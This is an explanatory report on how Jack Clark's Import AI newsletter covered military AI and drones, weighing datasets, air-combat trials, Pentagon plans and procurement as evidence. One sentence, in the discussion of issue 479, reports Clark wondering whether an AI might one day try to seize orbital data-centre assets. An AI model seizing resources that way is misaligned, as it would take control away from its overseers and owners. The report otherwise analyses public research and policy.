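# Import AI's coverage of military AI and drones, 2016 to 2025

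## The newsletter, its author and how its military items are written

Import AI is a weekly newsletter on artificial intelligence research that Jack Clark has written since August 2016. Clark is a former technology journalist who later co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Each issue covers several recent papers, products and government documents, and Clark adds his opinion of where they lead. The newsletter has covered armies, defence agencies and drones (uncrewed air, land or sea vehicles steered by a remote operator or their own software) since its first months, though it is not a defence publication. For nearly all of that time, Clark has worked at two of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Its dated issues therefore record what a well-placed observer thought of military AI before he could know how it would develop.

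### Clark's posts and his readers

Clark (2016) sent out the first *Import AI* on 1 August 2016, with short notes on image generators, biased training data and a Twitter account that altered famous faces. Three weeks later, in the fourth issue, Clark (2016) announced that he had joined OpenAI, then a nonprofit research lab, as strategy and communications director. He said his job was to explain AI to journalists, researchers and regulators, and that he would continue the newsletter in his spare time. He therefore wrote all but the first three issues after taking a job at an AI lab.

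Before that Clark was a reporter, and on the newsletter's Substack page he says he was the world's only neural network reporter, at Bloomberg, and earlier its only distributed systems reporter, at the technology news site The Register. He rose to policy director at OpenAI, then co-founded Anthropic in 2021. He was Anthropic's head of policy when he wrote *About*, the biography on his own site. *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, a more recent profile from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, lists him as head of public benefit.

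The same biographies give the newsletter's readership as more than 25,000 in the OECD's *Jack Clark*, from 2022, then 70,000 a week on Clark's own site, and then more than 100,000 in the ITU profile. These round numbers presumably come from Clark himself. Some readers worked in government research. In December 2016 Clark thanked "reader Jason Matheny of IARPA", the research agency of the US intelligence services, for sending in a list of datasets.

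Clark also had contacts in the defence world. He lists the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank on defence policy, among the bodies he has advised or worked with. According to CSET's *Jack Clark*, a profile from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, he was a research fellow there and took part in events with the US Army's Cyber Institute. These contacts let him report things that someone reading only papers would miss, but they and his ties to AI companies also gave him a stake in the subject. Early issues closed with news from his employer under the heading "OpenAI bits&pieces", and Anthropic later took on defence work and fell into a dispute with the Pentagon. His judgements on how AI companies should deal with armies are therefore not impartial, though they are often well informed.

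### The parts of an item

Clark's item on drone surveillance in *Import AI #98*, from June 2018, has nearly all the usual parts. It opens with a headline, "Drone AI paper provides a template for future surveillance", followed by a teaser line between two sets of dots, in which Clark complains that the researchers had not discussed the impact of their work. He then summarises the research, in which a team from Cambridge and two Indian institutes built a system that watches a crowd from a drone and picks out people who punch, kick, strangle, stab or shoot. Clark breaks the details into short labelled paragraphs. The team trained the system on about 2,000 images shot from a consumer drone while volunteers acted out aggression. It classified certain violent acts in those staged images with more than 90% accuracy, but Clark doubted that it would do as well on real violence. His own comment follows,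 and the item ends with links to the paper and a video.

In the comment, Clark asked researchers to acknowledge the "omni-use" nature of their work. The usual term, "dual use", describes technology with both civilian and military uses. "Omni-use" extends this to techniques that so many kinds of people can use in so many ways that two categories are too few.

Clark usually labels his comment "Why it matters" or, in later years, "Why this matters". In issue 98 the label was "Responsibility", and the earliest issues had no label. An item in 2016 was one paragraph that mixed fact, opinion and jokes. By issue 62, in 2017, Clark was listing a paper's components and results on separate lines, but his interpretation still had no fixed place. One item in that issue covers research by a defence contractor and the US Air Force's research laboratory that compared two programs for spotting vehicles from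 the air. One program ran in real time and was almost as accurate as the slower one. Clark called the results "fairly uninspiring", remarked that speed matters to people who use AI for security, and gave the laboratory a mock award for saying that it had "truthed" its data. He did not say what he thought the work meant for an air force.

The later form makes it much easier to separate a source's facts from Clark's own argument, as anyone quoting an item needs to do. In issue 479, from 2026, Clark summarised a report on weapons in space by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence arm. Nearly all of the item is the agency's material on Chinese and Russian systems for jamming, dazzling or destroying satellites. Clark discusses AI only under "Why this matters", where he expects companies to put data centres in orbit, which would make space more valuable and more contested,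 and wonders whether an AI might one day try to seize such assets.

In issue 480, while discussing a Meta sensor glove that records how hands handle objects, he wrote that he now reads papers by asking how an AI would use them, and he likened this to asking how an intelligence agency would. This habit partly explains why *Import AI* so often interprets civilian research in terms of security. These interpretations can be shrewd, but they are thought experiments about possible uses, not evidence of what any agency is doing.

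Each regular issue closes with a very short piece of science fiction. The feature began in issue 17, in November 2016, after Clark asked readers whether they wanted something "crazy&weird" and they voted yes. Clark (2016) renamed it "Tech Micro Tales" in issue 21, on 19 December, and it soon became "Tech Tales". A few of the stories have a military setting. In one, from issue 38 in April 2017, scientists leave a hundred robots in a bunker at a military facility in the American West to learn how to harvest energy from overhead lights. The robots learn to cooperate, then to specialise, and one night a group of them dismantles another for its parts. The military calls the experiment a pointless science project and asks for it to be defunded, though in private everyone is too fascinated by the robots to want them stopped. Such stories show what was on Clark's mind in a given month and are not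 forecasts.

### Items that Clark did not write

Other people wrote some of *Import AI*. A story in issue 19 came from a reader named Jack Galler, and from June 2018 another reader, Matthew van der Merwe, wrote a section called "AI Policy with Matthew van der Merwe". Clark edited the section lightly and put the credit line "All credit to Matthew, all blame to me" at the top. News about governments and their armies tends to go in a policy section, so a careless reader is most likely to mistake van der Merwe's words for Clark's in the military items.

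In issue 101, from 2018, for example, Clark ran three items by van der Merwe, the third about Chinese surveillance drones that look and fly like birds. Citing the *South China Morning Post*, van der Merwe wrote that Chinese government agencies had used the drones to watch civilians in five provinces, under the code name "doves". Each drone carried a camera and a navigation system. Real birds reportedly joined them in flight, and the disguise reportedly defeated many anti-drone systems, which have to tell drones from birds. On military use, van der Merwe noted only that it was under study. His own comment was about privacy, as he expected resistance if anyone flew such drones over civilians in the United States or Europe. Citing the item as a warning from Clark about Chinese stealth drones would misstate both its author and its point.

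Style helps to tell the two writers apart only within a narrow period. In issue 101, van der Merwe's items have no teaser line and end with "Why this matters", while Clark's have a teaser and mostly end with "Why it matters". Clark later adopted "Why this matters" himself, so the phrase can't be used to identify the writer of an item from another year. By 2026 the policy section was gone, and issue 480 has none. For the issues in between, the credit line is the way to identify the writer.

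### The earliest military items

The earliest item that could count as military appeared in the second issue, in August 2016. Clark wrote about a hacking contest that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had held in Las Vegas, in which seven computer systems attacked one another without human help. The winner, Mayhem, searched running programs for weaknesses and exploited them. It appeared to make many checks in parallel, then shift its effort to the most promising ones. Clark compared it to "a sophisticated, thieving octopus". He was interested in the technique and did not discuss why a defence agency might want it.

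The first item specifically about the armed forces is in issue 15, which went out around 7 November 2016, in the week of the US presidential election. It was headed "The future is… militarized AI" and was two sentences long. In the first, Clark passed on a *Financial Times* report that the US military considered AI and robotics as important strategically as its earlier development of nuclear weapons and precision munitions. In the second, he added that people in the defence world had told him they saw cognitive enhancement, by drugs or brain implants, as another key technology. A newspaper's account of an official view and a remark from unnamed contacts are thin evidence for such a large claim, but the item shows that Clark was interested in the subject by late 2016. A few weeks later, in issue 20, he pointed readers to an interview in which he had argued that nations would use AI as a lever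 of strategic power.

Clark (2017) first covered military drones in the twenty-third issue of *Import AI*, on 2 January 2017. He reported that the US Marine Corps would field 286 hand-held "nanodrones" for surveillance and navigation, and asked how soon a trained AI could fit inside a machine that small. He also linked to an AFP journalist's video of Iraqi forces shooting at an Islamic State drone that had dropped an explosive on a soldier, and to a film from Israel's air force. A separate item covered a paper on steering a group of robots with a headset that reads brain signals and eye movements.

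### Autonomy, swarms and jamming

A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, so that nobody has to steer each one separately. A large group of drones that each have their own pilot is not a swarm. The headset paper describes a swarm with a human in charge throughout. The operator's eye movements set the direction of the whole group, and two distinguishable mental states made it spread out or draw together.

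Autonomy means how much of a task a machine does without a human operator. It comes in degrees, and it is always autonomy at something. In issue 21 Clark described a drone that learned to find its way through a building purely in a 3D simulation and then did so in the real one. Such a drone has a good deal of autonomy in navigation and none in choosing targets, since it has no targets. (The use that occurred to Clark was showing flats to prospective tenants. Soldiers clearing a house would have an equally obvious use for it, which is dual use in its plainest form.)

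An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. In issue 37, from April 2017, Clark wrote about AirSpace, a startup that claimed its defence drones could identify a hostile drone and automatically fire a net at it. If the company's description was right, these drones meet the definition, even though they fire nets at other machines. Most of the moral argument about autonomous weapons concerns attacks on people, so it matters what a system attacks as well as whether it selects targets by itself.

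Electronic warfare means jamming or faking radio signals, including those that link a drone to its pilot. A jammer can stop a remotely flown drone but have much less effect on one that flies by its own software, which gives armies a reason to want more autonomy. The Chinese bird drones escaped notice through their shape and movement rather than through electronic warfare.

### What each kind of evidence can support

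Issue 23 put a purchase, two battlefield videos and a research paper within a few lines of one another. Each supports a different conclusion, but a reader could easily take them all as signs that military drones were advancing fast. For that reason, Clark's military items are best sorted by the evidence behind them rather than by date or country.

The paper describes tests of the headset on a handful of real robots and 128 simulated ones, which showed that one person could direct a group this way under those conditions. Clark opened the item with a forecast that armies would deploy a mixture of human-piloted and AI-piloted drones. He may well have been right, but the experiment provides no evidence either way.

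A trial by the eventual user is stronger evidence, because the user has less reason to flatter the product. In issue 25, in January 2017, Clark reported that the US military was pleased with TrueNorth, an IBM chip that identified images about as well as a high-end computer. The chip drew between a twentieth and a thirtieth of the power of a rival Nvidia processor, though the military found that it took more work to set up. But good test results can mislead. In issue 29 Clark retold a story, which he called apocryphal, about software from the 1980s that was meant to find Soviet tanks in satellite photographs. It did perfectly in tests and little better than chance in service, because every test picture with a tank in it also had a cloud, and the software had learned to find clouds. He told the story because of a new paper on a real failure of the same kind, in which programs that seemed to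 read a person's sex from the iris had often learned to detect mascara.

Plans, budgets and contracts are evidence of intention. The order for 286 nanodrones shows that the Marine Corps wanted them and was ready to pay, but not how well they flew or what their software could do. Clark remarked in the same item that a decent system for tracking the complexity of drone software would be helpful. Official assessments of a rival's plans are weaker evidence still. The Defense Intelligence Agency's statement that China "may field" laser weapons in orbit by the late 2020s is an estimate, and the agency belongs to a military that competes with China's.

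Reports from a war can show that something has happened. The AFP video is good evidence that Islamic State, which had no aircraft industry, was using drones to drop explosives by the start of 2017. No laboratory result could have established this proliferation, the spread of a capability to more states, groups or people. But footage is poor evidence about autonomy, because it rarely reveals whether a pilot or a program was flying. Much of it also comes from one of the combatants. Clark was careful about this, describing Israel's film as one "claiming to depict" fighter jets shooting down a Hamas drone.

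## Research papers and datasets: what published work suggested about future weapons

A drone that could attack without a pilot would have to recognise its target, steer itself there and keep going if someone jammed its radio. The papers that follow describe parts of such a machine, mostly developed for other purposes, but none describes the whole. Clark asked what would happen when somebody put the parts together. His military readings therefore depend on two claims, that the part works and that an army will use it. The papers can support the first claim but rarely contain evidence for the second. When they do, it is usually in the list of authors rather than in the results.

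### Recognising people, ships and aircraft

The violence-spotting drone system in issue 98 scored above 90% on some kinds of attack, but only in pictures the team had staged. Such scores may mean little, because a program trained on staged pictures might learn to recognise acting instead of violence, much as the tank-spotting program supposedly learned to recognise clouds. Clark put most of the system's flaws down to the pictures. The researchers planned to try it at a music festival in India later that month, which would have been a fair test of false alarms but not of whether it could spot a real stabbing. They built the system for surveillance, and Clark raised repression as a possible misuse but did not mention war.

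By 2024 he was reading this sort of work with Ukraine in mind. In *Import AI 360* (2024), he covered BioDrone, a set of 600 videos that researchers from three Chinese institutions and two American universities had filmed from a drone with flapping wings. The videos are hard for tracking software, which has to keep a box around one object from frame to frame, because the flapping shakes the camera and most shots show very small objects from steeply above. The team filmed in three kinds of light, labelled 304,209 frames by hand, and marked when something hid the object.

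Clark acknowledged that the researchers had not discussed warfare. He connected their work to two trends, the use of cheap drones in the Ukraine war and the arrival of drones that pass for birds, like the Chinese "doves" in issue 101. He thought BioDrone was just what someone would need to build target identification that exploited both. The dataset sounds menacing partly because of the word "target", which in tracking research means whatever the software follows, whether a cyclist or a tank. Clark's headline for the item used the field's ordinary term, "target tracking", but the issue's title shortened this to "drone targeting dataset", which sounds like a weapons project. The dual use is still real, because software that can keep track of a small, blurred shape from a shaking camera will work for a soldier as well as for a biologist.

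The Zhousidun ("Zeus's Shield") dataset is much harder to interpret as innocent. *Import AI 374* (2024) reports that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley found it on Roboflow, an American site that hosts AI data. It consists of 608 pictures of American Arleigh Burke-class destroyers and other allied warships, some taken from satellites, with boxes drawn around the radars and missile launchers. An attacker who could identify those parts could aim at a ship's defences instead of its hull.

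The Berkeley team tested how useful the pictures were by training YOLOv8, a standard object-detection program, on them. The resulting model had limited ability to find targets in the real world, and the researchers thought it unlikely that any military would field it. But they were struck that so few public pictures made such a good starting point. They noted that someone could develop a method on this small set and then apply it to a much larger and more sophisticated one. Clark added, labelling it speculation, that drones and planes might gather the larger set over places like the South China Sea.

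It is unclear who made Zhousidun, although the headline called it "suspiciously military-relevant". The Berkeley researchers suspected that somebody had published it by accident, based on its subject and the account that shared it, which seemed to belong to an academic. Clark allowed that a lone enthusiast for American warships could also have made it. He named no Chinese laboratory, contract or military user in his item.

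American organizations do comparable work under their own names. In *Import AI 200* (2020), Clark described RarePlanes, a dataset that combines real satellite pictures with computer-generated ones to train software to identify aircraft. In-Q-Tel, a CIA-backed investment firm, made it with AI Reverie, a startup it had invested in. In the Zhousidun item, Clark also noted that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit was running a public contest for software that spots unregulated fishing boats, and that the winning software might have military uses. A Chinese analyst who applied Clark's method to that contest would have a stronger case than the one against Zhousidun, because the contest's military sponsor is on record.

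### Fooling the software and finding the drone

Programs that recognise aircraft give armies a reason to learn how to fool them. *Import AI 213* (2020) covers an attempt by Dutch researchers, some of them affiliated with the Netherlands' Ministry of Defence. They used adversarial examples, which are visual patterns designed to make an image-recognition program go wrong. The team added such patterns to satellite pictures of fighter jets and other military equipment, and YOLOv2, an older relative of the program that Berkeley used, misidentified what it was looking at. (Clark's headline had it seeing a sunflower.)

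Clark rightly called this a proof of concept. The attacker needs to know what kind of program the enemy uses, and an enemy who runs several programs on the same picture may catch what one of them misses. The researchers also altered pictures rather than actual planes, and a pattern painted on a real wing would have to work in shadow, under dirt and from an awkward angle. Clark was more interested in who had done the research. He took the involvement of people from a defence ministry as a sign of growing military interest in attacking and protecting AI systems, a modest conclusion that doesn't depend on the camouflage working.

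A drone in flight is harder to find than a parked jet because it may cover only a few pixels and cross a busy background. Chinese researchers have held public contests on the problem. For the one covered in *Import AI 264* (2021), they supplied 280 thermal infrared videos of drones, from tiny consumer models to large industrial ones. The winning team, from Beijing Institute of Technology, used a Siamese network, which compares a stored picture of the drone with regions of each new frame to find the best match. The other two leading teams, also from Chinese universities, both built on an existing tracker called SuperDIMP, and one of them combined the results of several trackers by voting. The organisers described such software as a crucial part of a "UAV-defense system" (a UAV is an unmanned aerial vehicle, or drone), which would be useful to airports as well as armies. Clark added no closing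 comment to the item.

Four years later another Chinese group published a harder test, CST Anti-UAV, which Clark described in *Import AI 423* (2025). Researchers at Nanchang Hangkong University, Beihang University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences spent more than 2,000 hours labelling its 220 thermal videos. The videos contain 78,224 tiny objects, 4.5 times as many as earlier large datasets. The researchers deliberately included situations in which trackers fail because a drone passes behind something, leaves the picture, or is about as warm as its background and so fades from the thermal image.

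The best existing tracker scored 35.92% on the researchers' main measure, which reflects how closely the software's box follows the drone. The equivalent figure on other drone-tracking data was 67.69%. The score was lower because the researchers had picked harder scenes, which suggests that scores from the easier datasets greatly overstate how well this software would track a small drone over a city.

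The researchers hoped their work would speed up the real-world use of camera-based anti-drone systems. Clark extended the idea to war, under the heading "future wars need AI that can see AI systems". The heading doesn't fit well with his report in *Import AI 403*, five months earlier, that most drones used very little AI and that human pilots did the great majority of the flying in Ukraine. Defenders need to see those drones too, and a tracker finds a drone by its heat and shape regardless of who or what is steering it.

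### Flying without a pilot

Racing is a hard test for a drone's software, which has to work out the drone's position from fast, blurred pictures taken close to obstacles. In *Import AI 148* (2019), Clark covered a drone racing dataset from the University of Zurich and ETH Zurich. It holds 27 flights, some in a warehouse and some around trees in a field. The drone carried a fisheye camera, motion sensors and an event camera, which registers changes in brightness instead of taking whole pictures. A separate tracking system recorded the drone's true path, so anyone can check how accurately a program estimates its position. The researchers justified the work by arguing that self-driving cars no longer posed a hard enough problem, since they mostly move on a flat surface, accelerate gently and have room for a large computer.

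Clark went much further, expecting that drones able to sense and adapt for themselves would open up many commercial uses and change the calculations of armies and terrorists. He also wrote that drones would revolutionise the economy and warfare even without much autonomy. Twenty-seven recorded flights are no evidence for either forecast, but there was other evidence of the defence industry's interest in racing. Meyer reported in *Drone Wars* (2018) that the American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin had offered millions in prizes the previous September for AI that could beat human racing pilots.

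Swift, an autonomous drone that learned by trial and error in simulation and from data gathered in real flight, eventually won several races against three human champions, using only the sensors it carried. Clark put "Drone VS human (Drone wins)" in the title of *Import AI 340* (2023), and drone racing was in a title again in *Import AI 460* (2026). Racing is easier for software than combat, though, because the gates don't move and nobody on the course is jamming, hiding or shooting.

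In *Import AI 397* (January 2025), Clark covered a workshop on maritime computer vision. The workshop ran five contests, several of them for uncrewed surface vessels, or drone boats.

| Contest | Entries | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating the distance to navigation marks | 60 from 6 teams | Nanjing University of Science and Technology, China |
| Separating obstacles, water and sky | 59 from 16 teams | GIST AI Lab, South Korea |
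| Obstacle detection on a small, low-power device | 26 from 4 teams | Dalian Maritime University, China |
| Labelling each obstacle individually | 21 from 7 teams | Fraunhofer IOSB, Germany |
| Restoring underwater images | 40 from 8 teams | Nanjing University of Science and Technology, China |

Two of the contests set limits relevant to building a cheap boat. The distance contest limited models to 50 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The low-power contest required software to process at least 30 frames a second on a small device made by Luxonis, because powerful hardware uses too much energy for a small vessel.

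The organisers' descriptions that Clark quoted cover navigation, obstacles and underwater species, and Clark himself raised the connection to war. He noted that cheap, mostly human-driven sea drones had already changed the fighting between Russia and Ukraine. He asked, without suggesting a date, how long it would be before techniques like these appeared on such craft, in a conflict between great powers or in waters with pirates. The size and speed limits are the best support for the idea that the techniques could spread this way, since software that fits on a small civilian boat will fit on a small armed one. The Chinese victories, which particularly interested him, are weaker evidence, because one university won two of the three, Dalian had only three rivals, and the contest with by far the most teams went to South Korea.

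CognitiveDrone, which Clark covered in issue 403 in March 2025, came from the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology in Russia. It was designed to let a drone follow instructions that require some reasoning, such as flying through the gate whose number equals 2+2. Qwen2.5, a language model with 7 billion parameters, first rewrites this as an order to fly through the green gate with the number 4. OpenVLA, a second model of the same size, then uses the new order and camera images to steer the drone towards the gate in small steps. OpenVLA doesn't have to do the sum because the new order identifies the gate by its appearance.

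The researchers set three kinds of task. Some required arithmetic or similar reasoning, some required the drone to tell apart letters, numbers, company logos or pictures of animals, and some required it to identify people from a written description of their appearance. Clark listed the last kind without comment, but it is arguably closer to what a weapon does than the arithmetic is. A machine that finds whoever fits a description helps select a person, even if a human wrote the description.

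All the training and testing took place in a simulator. Clark reported no success rates, so his account shows that the two models can work together but not how often the drone reached the right gate. Relying on simulation doesn't rule the idea out, since Swift and the building-exploring drone in issue 21 also learned that way, but those two then flew in the real world. A simulated drone also doesn't have to carry its computer. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the two models would need about 28 gigabytes of memory, compared with 0.1 gigabytes for a model at the maritime contest's limit. The larger requirement is a serious obstacle for cheap drones that an army expects to lose.

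Clark called the work "a proof-of-concept for an inevitable future". The Skolkovo experiment supports the claim of a proof of concept, but the claim of inevitability rests on Clark's separate argument that jamming will push armies towards autonomy. His title for the issue, "Russia's reasoning drones", also makes a university experiment sound like a national programme. The team's nationality is less worrying than its use of widely available components. Anyone can download Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and a group in another country could assemble much the same system.

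### Swarms

In issue 148, Clark described what drones had already done to warfare and gave the example that "swarms of drones can obviate aircraft carriers". He cited no source, and the racing dataset was unrelated to the claim. Over the next few years, swarm researchers had much smaller ambitions.

In *Decentralized Control of Quadrotor Swarms with End-to-end Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Batra, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained small four-rotor drones by trial and error in simulation. Each drone ran its own controller, without a central computer, and tracked only six neighbours, so adding drones to the group did not increase the computing each one had to do. In simulation, groups of up to 32 drones avoided one another and moving obstacles, and cooperated in chases. Real drones showed simpler behaviour, such as holding position and swapping places. One of the real-world exercises was called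 "swarm-vs-swarm", though the drones did not fight.

A year later, a team at Zhejiang University in China flew ten palm-sized drones through a bamboo forest, as The Star reported in *Drone swarms can now navigate themselves through thick forest* (2022). Each drone carried a depth camera, an altitude sensor and a computer, and the swarm found its own way between the branches and over uneven ground. This is much better evidence than a simulation that a swarm can navigate in a cluttered place, but it doesn't show that a swarm could threaten an aircraft carrier.

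Clark covered a team of cooperating drones in issue 397, a few items after the one on sea drones, and did not connect it with war. Researchers at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden had sent three drones into a large underground mine to inspect equipment. The drones used radio contact only to divide up the tasks, and each could finish its own task if communication failed, as it often does in a mine. Clark was delighted that the paper contained no machine learning, and took it as a reminder that useful systems do not need advanced AI. The design may nevertheless be the most relevant of those discussed here for a battlefield full of jammers, because a swarm that depends on constant radio contact is easy to break up.

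### Authors, secrecy and the limits of a paper

Many of these papers came from China, but Clark picked items that struck him, so their number does not measure Chinese effort. The Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, gave a somewhat better measure in *Giving Precision Munitions Eyes and a Brain*. It made a rough count of Chinese journal papers on "military target recognition" and found that they increased "by an average of 20 percent from 2016 to 2019". Many of the papers only reviewed existing research, so the think tank treated the count as a sign of how much attention the subject was getting in Chinese military circles rather than of progress.

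Clark's coverage of such work continued in 2026 with *Import AI 450*, on a Chinese electronic warfare model called MERLIN. The team behind it included researchers from China's National University of Defense Technology, and they wrote that systems like theirs could help to plan the jamming of hostile signals. The team trained MERLIN on 100,000 radio signals paired with text, and it beat GPT-5 and other general-purpose models on every reasoning task in their test, including the choice of jamming strategy. In a war, it would have to beat the specialised systems that armies already use, and Clark found it hard to compare MERLIN with those because so much of electronic warfare is classified. He still expected AI to overtake them at some point.

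Because of secrecy, published research can lead readers to underestimate or overestimate what an army has. An army may own something far better than MERLIN and never mention it, or it may have nothing of the kind in service while its university publishes freely. A paper can establish that a technique worked in a particular test and that people at a named institution thought it worth their time. Other evidence is needed to tell whether any force has fielded the technique or intends to, and how well it would work in combat. The people who set a benchmark are not usually trying to defeat the software, as an enemy would be. When the Dutch researchers did try, a few added patterns were enough to hide a fighter jet.

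## Trials, military plans, contracts and the war in Ukraine

In August 2020 DARPA ran AlphaDogfight, a contest that set eight teams' programs against one another in simulated F-16 fighters, then matched the best one against an experienced Air Force pilot with the call sign Banger. The program won 5–0. Clark covered the match that week in *Import AI 211* and called the result "a genuinely big deal". He thought it "fairly unlikely" that the program's skill would fail to carry over to real aircraft, and the US military has since flown enough tests to check that prediction.

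### From the simulator to a real F-16

The winning program came from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*, it scored 213 kills against the other programs, mostly by attacking hard and early, and was shot down 16 times. Banger, who flew with a virtual-reality headset and joystick, had watched those fights and tried to evade. He lasted longer than some of the programs but never fired a shot.

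Part of Heron's advantage came from the program's access to the simulator's state, which included exact data on position and movement. A pilot in a close fight has to keep the other aircraft in sight and judge its speed and direction by eye, but the program could not lose track of Banger or misjudge his turn. Clark reported this limitation of the contest. He also passed on a national security reporter's observations that the program flew constantly on the edge of a stall and that its perfect aim could be very useful. The exact position data presumably made that aim easier. The developers had also not yet trained the program to follow the rules that keep pilots safe, as The Washington Times (2024) reported from a later DARPA video.

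Western air forces bet in the 2010s on what Clark called "centaur" pilots, who combine with their machines into something better than either alone. He saw the expensive F-35 fighter as a product of that bet, and after the AlphaDogfight result he asked whether it was so clear that a human with a machine would fight better than a machine by itself. The contest did not test this, because nobody entered a human with an AI assistant. DARPA drew almost the opposite lesson. In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), the programme's manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, said the agency could now start teaming humans with machines, with software doing the dogfighting while the pilot supervised several aircraft. DARPA had planned this before the contest began, so neither its conclusion nor Clark's rested on the result.

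Clark gave two reasons for expecting the skill to transfer: the simulators were extraordinarily advanced, and people typically have to solve a problem in simulation before they can solve it in reality. The second reason is weak, because solving a problem in simulation doesn't guarantee that it can be solved in reality. Clark had been more careful two years earlier, when he said he would stay sceptical of a technique for tracking wildfires with simulated drones until someone tested it on real ones. Javorsek was also careful, telling Fortune (2020), "We pilots never trust anything that's in simulation and modeling alone."

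Real flights began in December 2022, when programs from four developers flew the X-62A, an F-16 that the Air Force had rebuilt as a test aircraft. They flew against simulated opponents with simulated weapons, and a safety pilot was on board. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reported no major problems but "some differences" from the simulations. In 2023 the programs flew against a human pilot in a second F-16. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) described a cautious build-up from defensive manoeuvres to nose-to-nose passes, with the jets as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles an hour. The safety pilots could switch the AI off but never had to during the dogfights.

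So the programs could handle a real jet in a fast, close engagement, much as Clark had expected. But over 21 flights the team had to change more than 100,000 lines of software and reprogram the agents almost daily, according to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*. There is no public score to compare with the 5–0. Defense One (2024) reported that when reporters asked who had won, the new programme manager replied that the question missed the nuance of the testing.

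More important, the programs still did not have to find their opponent. Search (2025) explained in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* that the agent in the X-62A received the other aircraft's data directly. That might amount to fewer than 100 numbers, whereas real sensors can produce megabits of data every second, some of it wrong. A radar warning receiver can report threats that don't exist, and an infrared camera can lose an aircraft against the sky. The X-62A agent therefore had the same main advantage in the air that Heron had in the simulator. Search, an Air Force test pilot, was introducing his own training tool and had some interest in stressing the existing programme's gaps, but how the agent got its data is a matter of fact.

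Dogfights take place within sight of the enemy, but *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) notes that combat beyond visual range has gradually become the main type as sensors and missiles have improved. Out-turning a pilot at 2,000 feet doesn't show that a program can interpret an ambiguous radar return from an aircraft it can't see.

The US military is now working on that problem. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying an F-16 from the ordinary fleet, fitted with a kit that automates its controls and sensors and lets the pilot take over with a switch. The next phase will involve several aircraft and combat beyond visual range. The outgoing manager, Brigadier General James Valpiani, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform in a real war and how far anyone could trust it there. Six years after AlphaDogfight,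 Clark's prediction has held up for flying a jet, but the part about winning a fight using the jet's own sensors has not been tested in public.

### Plans and warnings

In *Import AI 115*, from October 2018, Clark covered two official publications with longer timelines, including the Pentagon's roadmap for uncrewed systems up to 2042. The roadmap's goals began with more cooperation with private companies, followed by augmented and virtual reality by about 2029 and "highly autonomous" machines capable of persistent sensing by 2042. Another goal was to give troops an armed robotic "wingman" between 2029 and 2042, with a human controlling its fire.

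According to C4ISRNET, a defence technology publication, the Pentagon expected the wingman to do most of the work of identifying, tracking and ranking targets, then leave the decision to engage to the operator. Such a drone would not be an autonomous weapon, because a person would still have to approve the attack, but that person would be choosing from a list that software had drawn up. In the near term, the Pentagon planned only to assess lethal autonomous weapons.

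Clark took the roadmap as a sign that armies' use of AI was a matter of "when" and not "if". He was struck that official planning now included researchers' worries about AI's reliability. The Pentagon had spent about $4.2 billion on uncrewed systems in 2017, split roughly equally between research and procurement, and he reasoned that a steady budget of that size would fund a lot of research. If anything he was too conservative, since C4ISRNET reported that the 2018 budget for drones and robots was already the largest ever. DARPA now plans for pilots to command teams of uncrewed aircraft, so the armed wingman looks roughly on schedule, though the target spans 13 years, which makes it easy to meet.

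The other publication was a paper by researchers at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Cranfield's defence and security doctoral centre and IBM, on why AI would be hard to use in war. Some of their reasons were technical. An army needs to be able to guarantee that a system will never make certain "high regret" mistakes, such as firing at the wrong target. The system may have only a handful of examples to learn from, and an enemy may be trying to fool it. It may have to run on weak computers in the field. The army may also need to share the system with allies during an operation and take back sole control afterwards, a requirement few civilian developers face.

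Their other reasons concerned procurement, and these have held up best. British defence had contracted out much of its computing, often on terms that made it hard to add AI to existing systems. Small companies were a promising source of AI, but the ministry would have to plan for what happened to a system if its supplier went bankrupt. Clark expected military AI to cause accidents, and the paper encouraged him because it showed that people in defence were thinking about them.

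*Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes much the same obstacles as the 2018 paper and presents them as unresolved. Recent reforms have made British procurement faster, but they have not necessarily dealt with questions particular to AI, such as who holds the rights to data and models, or what to do when a system's behaviour drifts after delivery. Even so, in January 2026 the Ministry of Defence named 26 companies that will work for four years on software to support targeting decisions, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*.

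In late 2017, in issue 72, Clark had covered the annual report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The commissioners were more alarmed, warning that whoever led in AI would gain the highest profits and a military edge. They cited more than $7 billion in pledges by Chinese local governments as evidence of China's effort, compared with the $1.1 billion the US government had invested in unclassified AI research in 2015.

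Clark acknowledged that full figures were hard to get and that both countries probably had secret budgets, but concluded that all signs pointed to heavy Chinese investment and American underinvestment. The figures he compared don't support so strong a conclusion. One is a total of promises, with no period given in the passage he quoted, the other is a single year's spending, and neither measures military capability. His political prediction was sounder. He wrote that a sensible government would put vast sums into basic research, but that American politicians would more likely turn to aggressive measures such as tighter screening of foreign investment. Five years later, he reported that US export controls had cut China off from the most advanced AI chips.

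### Contracts and what they buy

The smallest purchase Clark covered in this group may be the easiest to learn from. Clark (2018), in *Import AI 116*, described a British competition to build robots that carry supplies over the last stretch to frontline troops. Five consortiums shared about £3.8 million to develop prototypes that included self-flying powered paragliders and hoverbikes. Clark argued that armies speed up robotics by creating markets for machines nobody else would order yet, and that this could help hardware catch up with software. The sum is tiny, but the argument doesn't need a large one. It needs an army that pays for prototypes and then tests them, and this competition did both. (The same issue has news of JEDI, a $10 billion Pentagon cloud-computing contract from which Google had just withdrawn its bid. Those items are van der Merwe's.)

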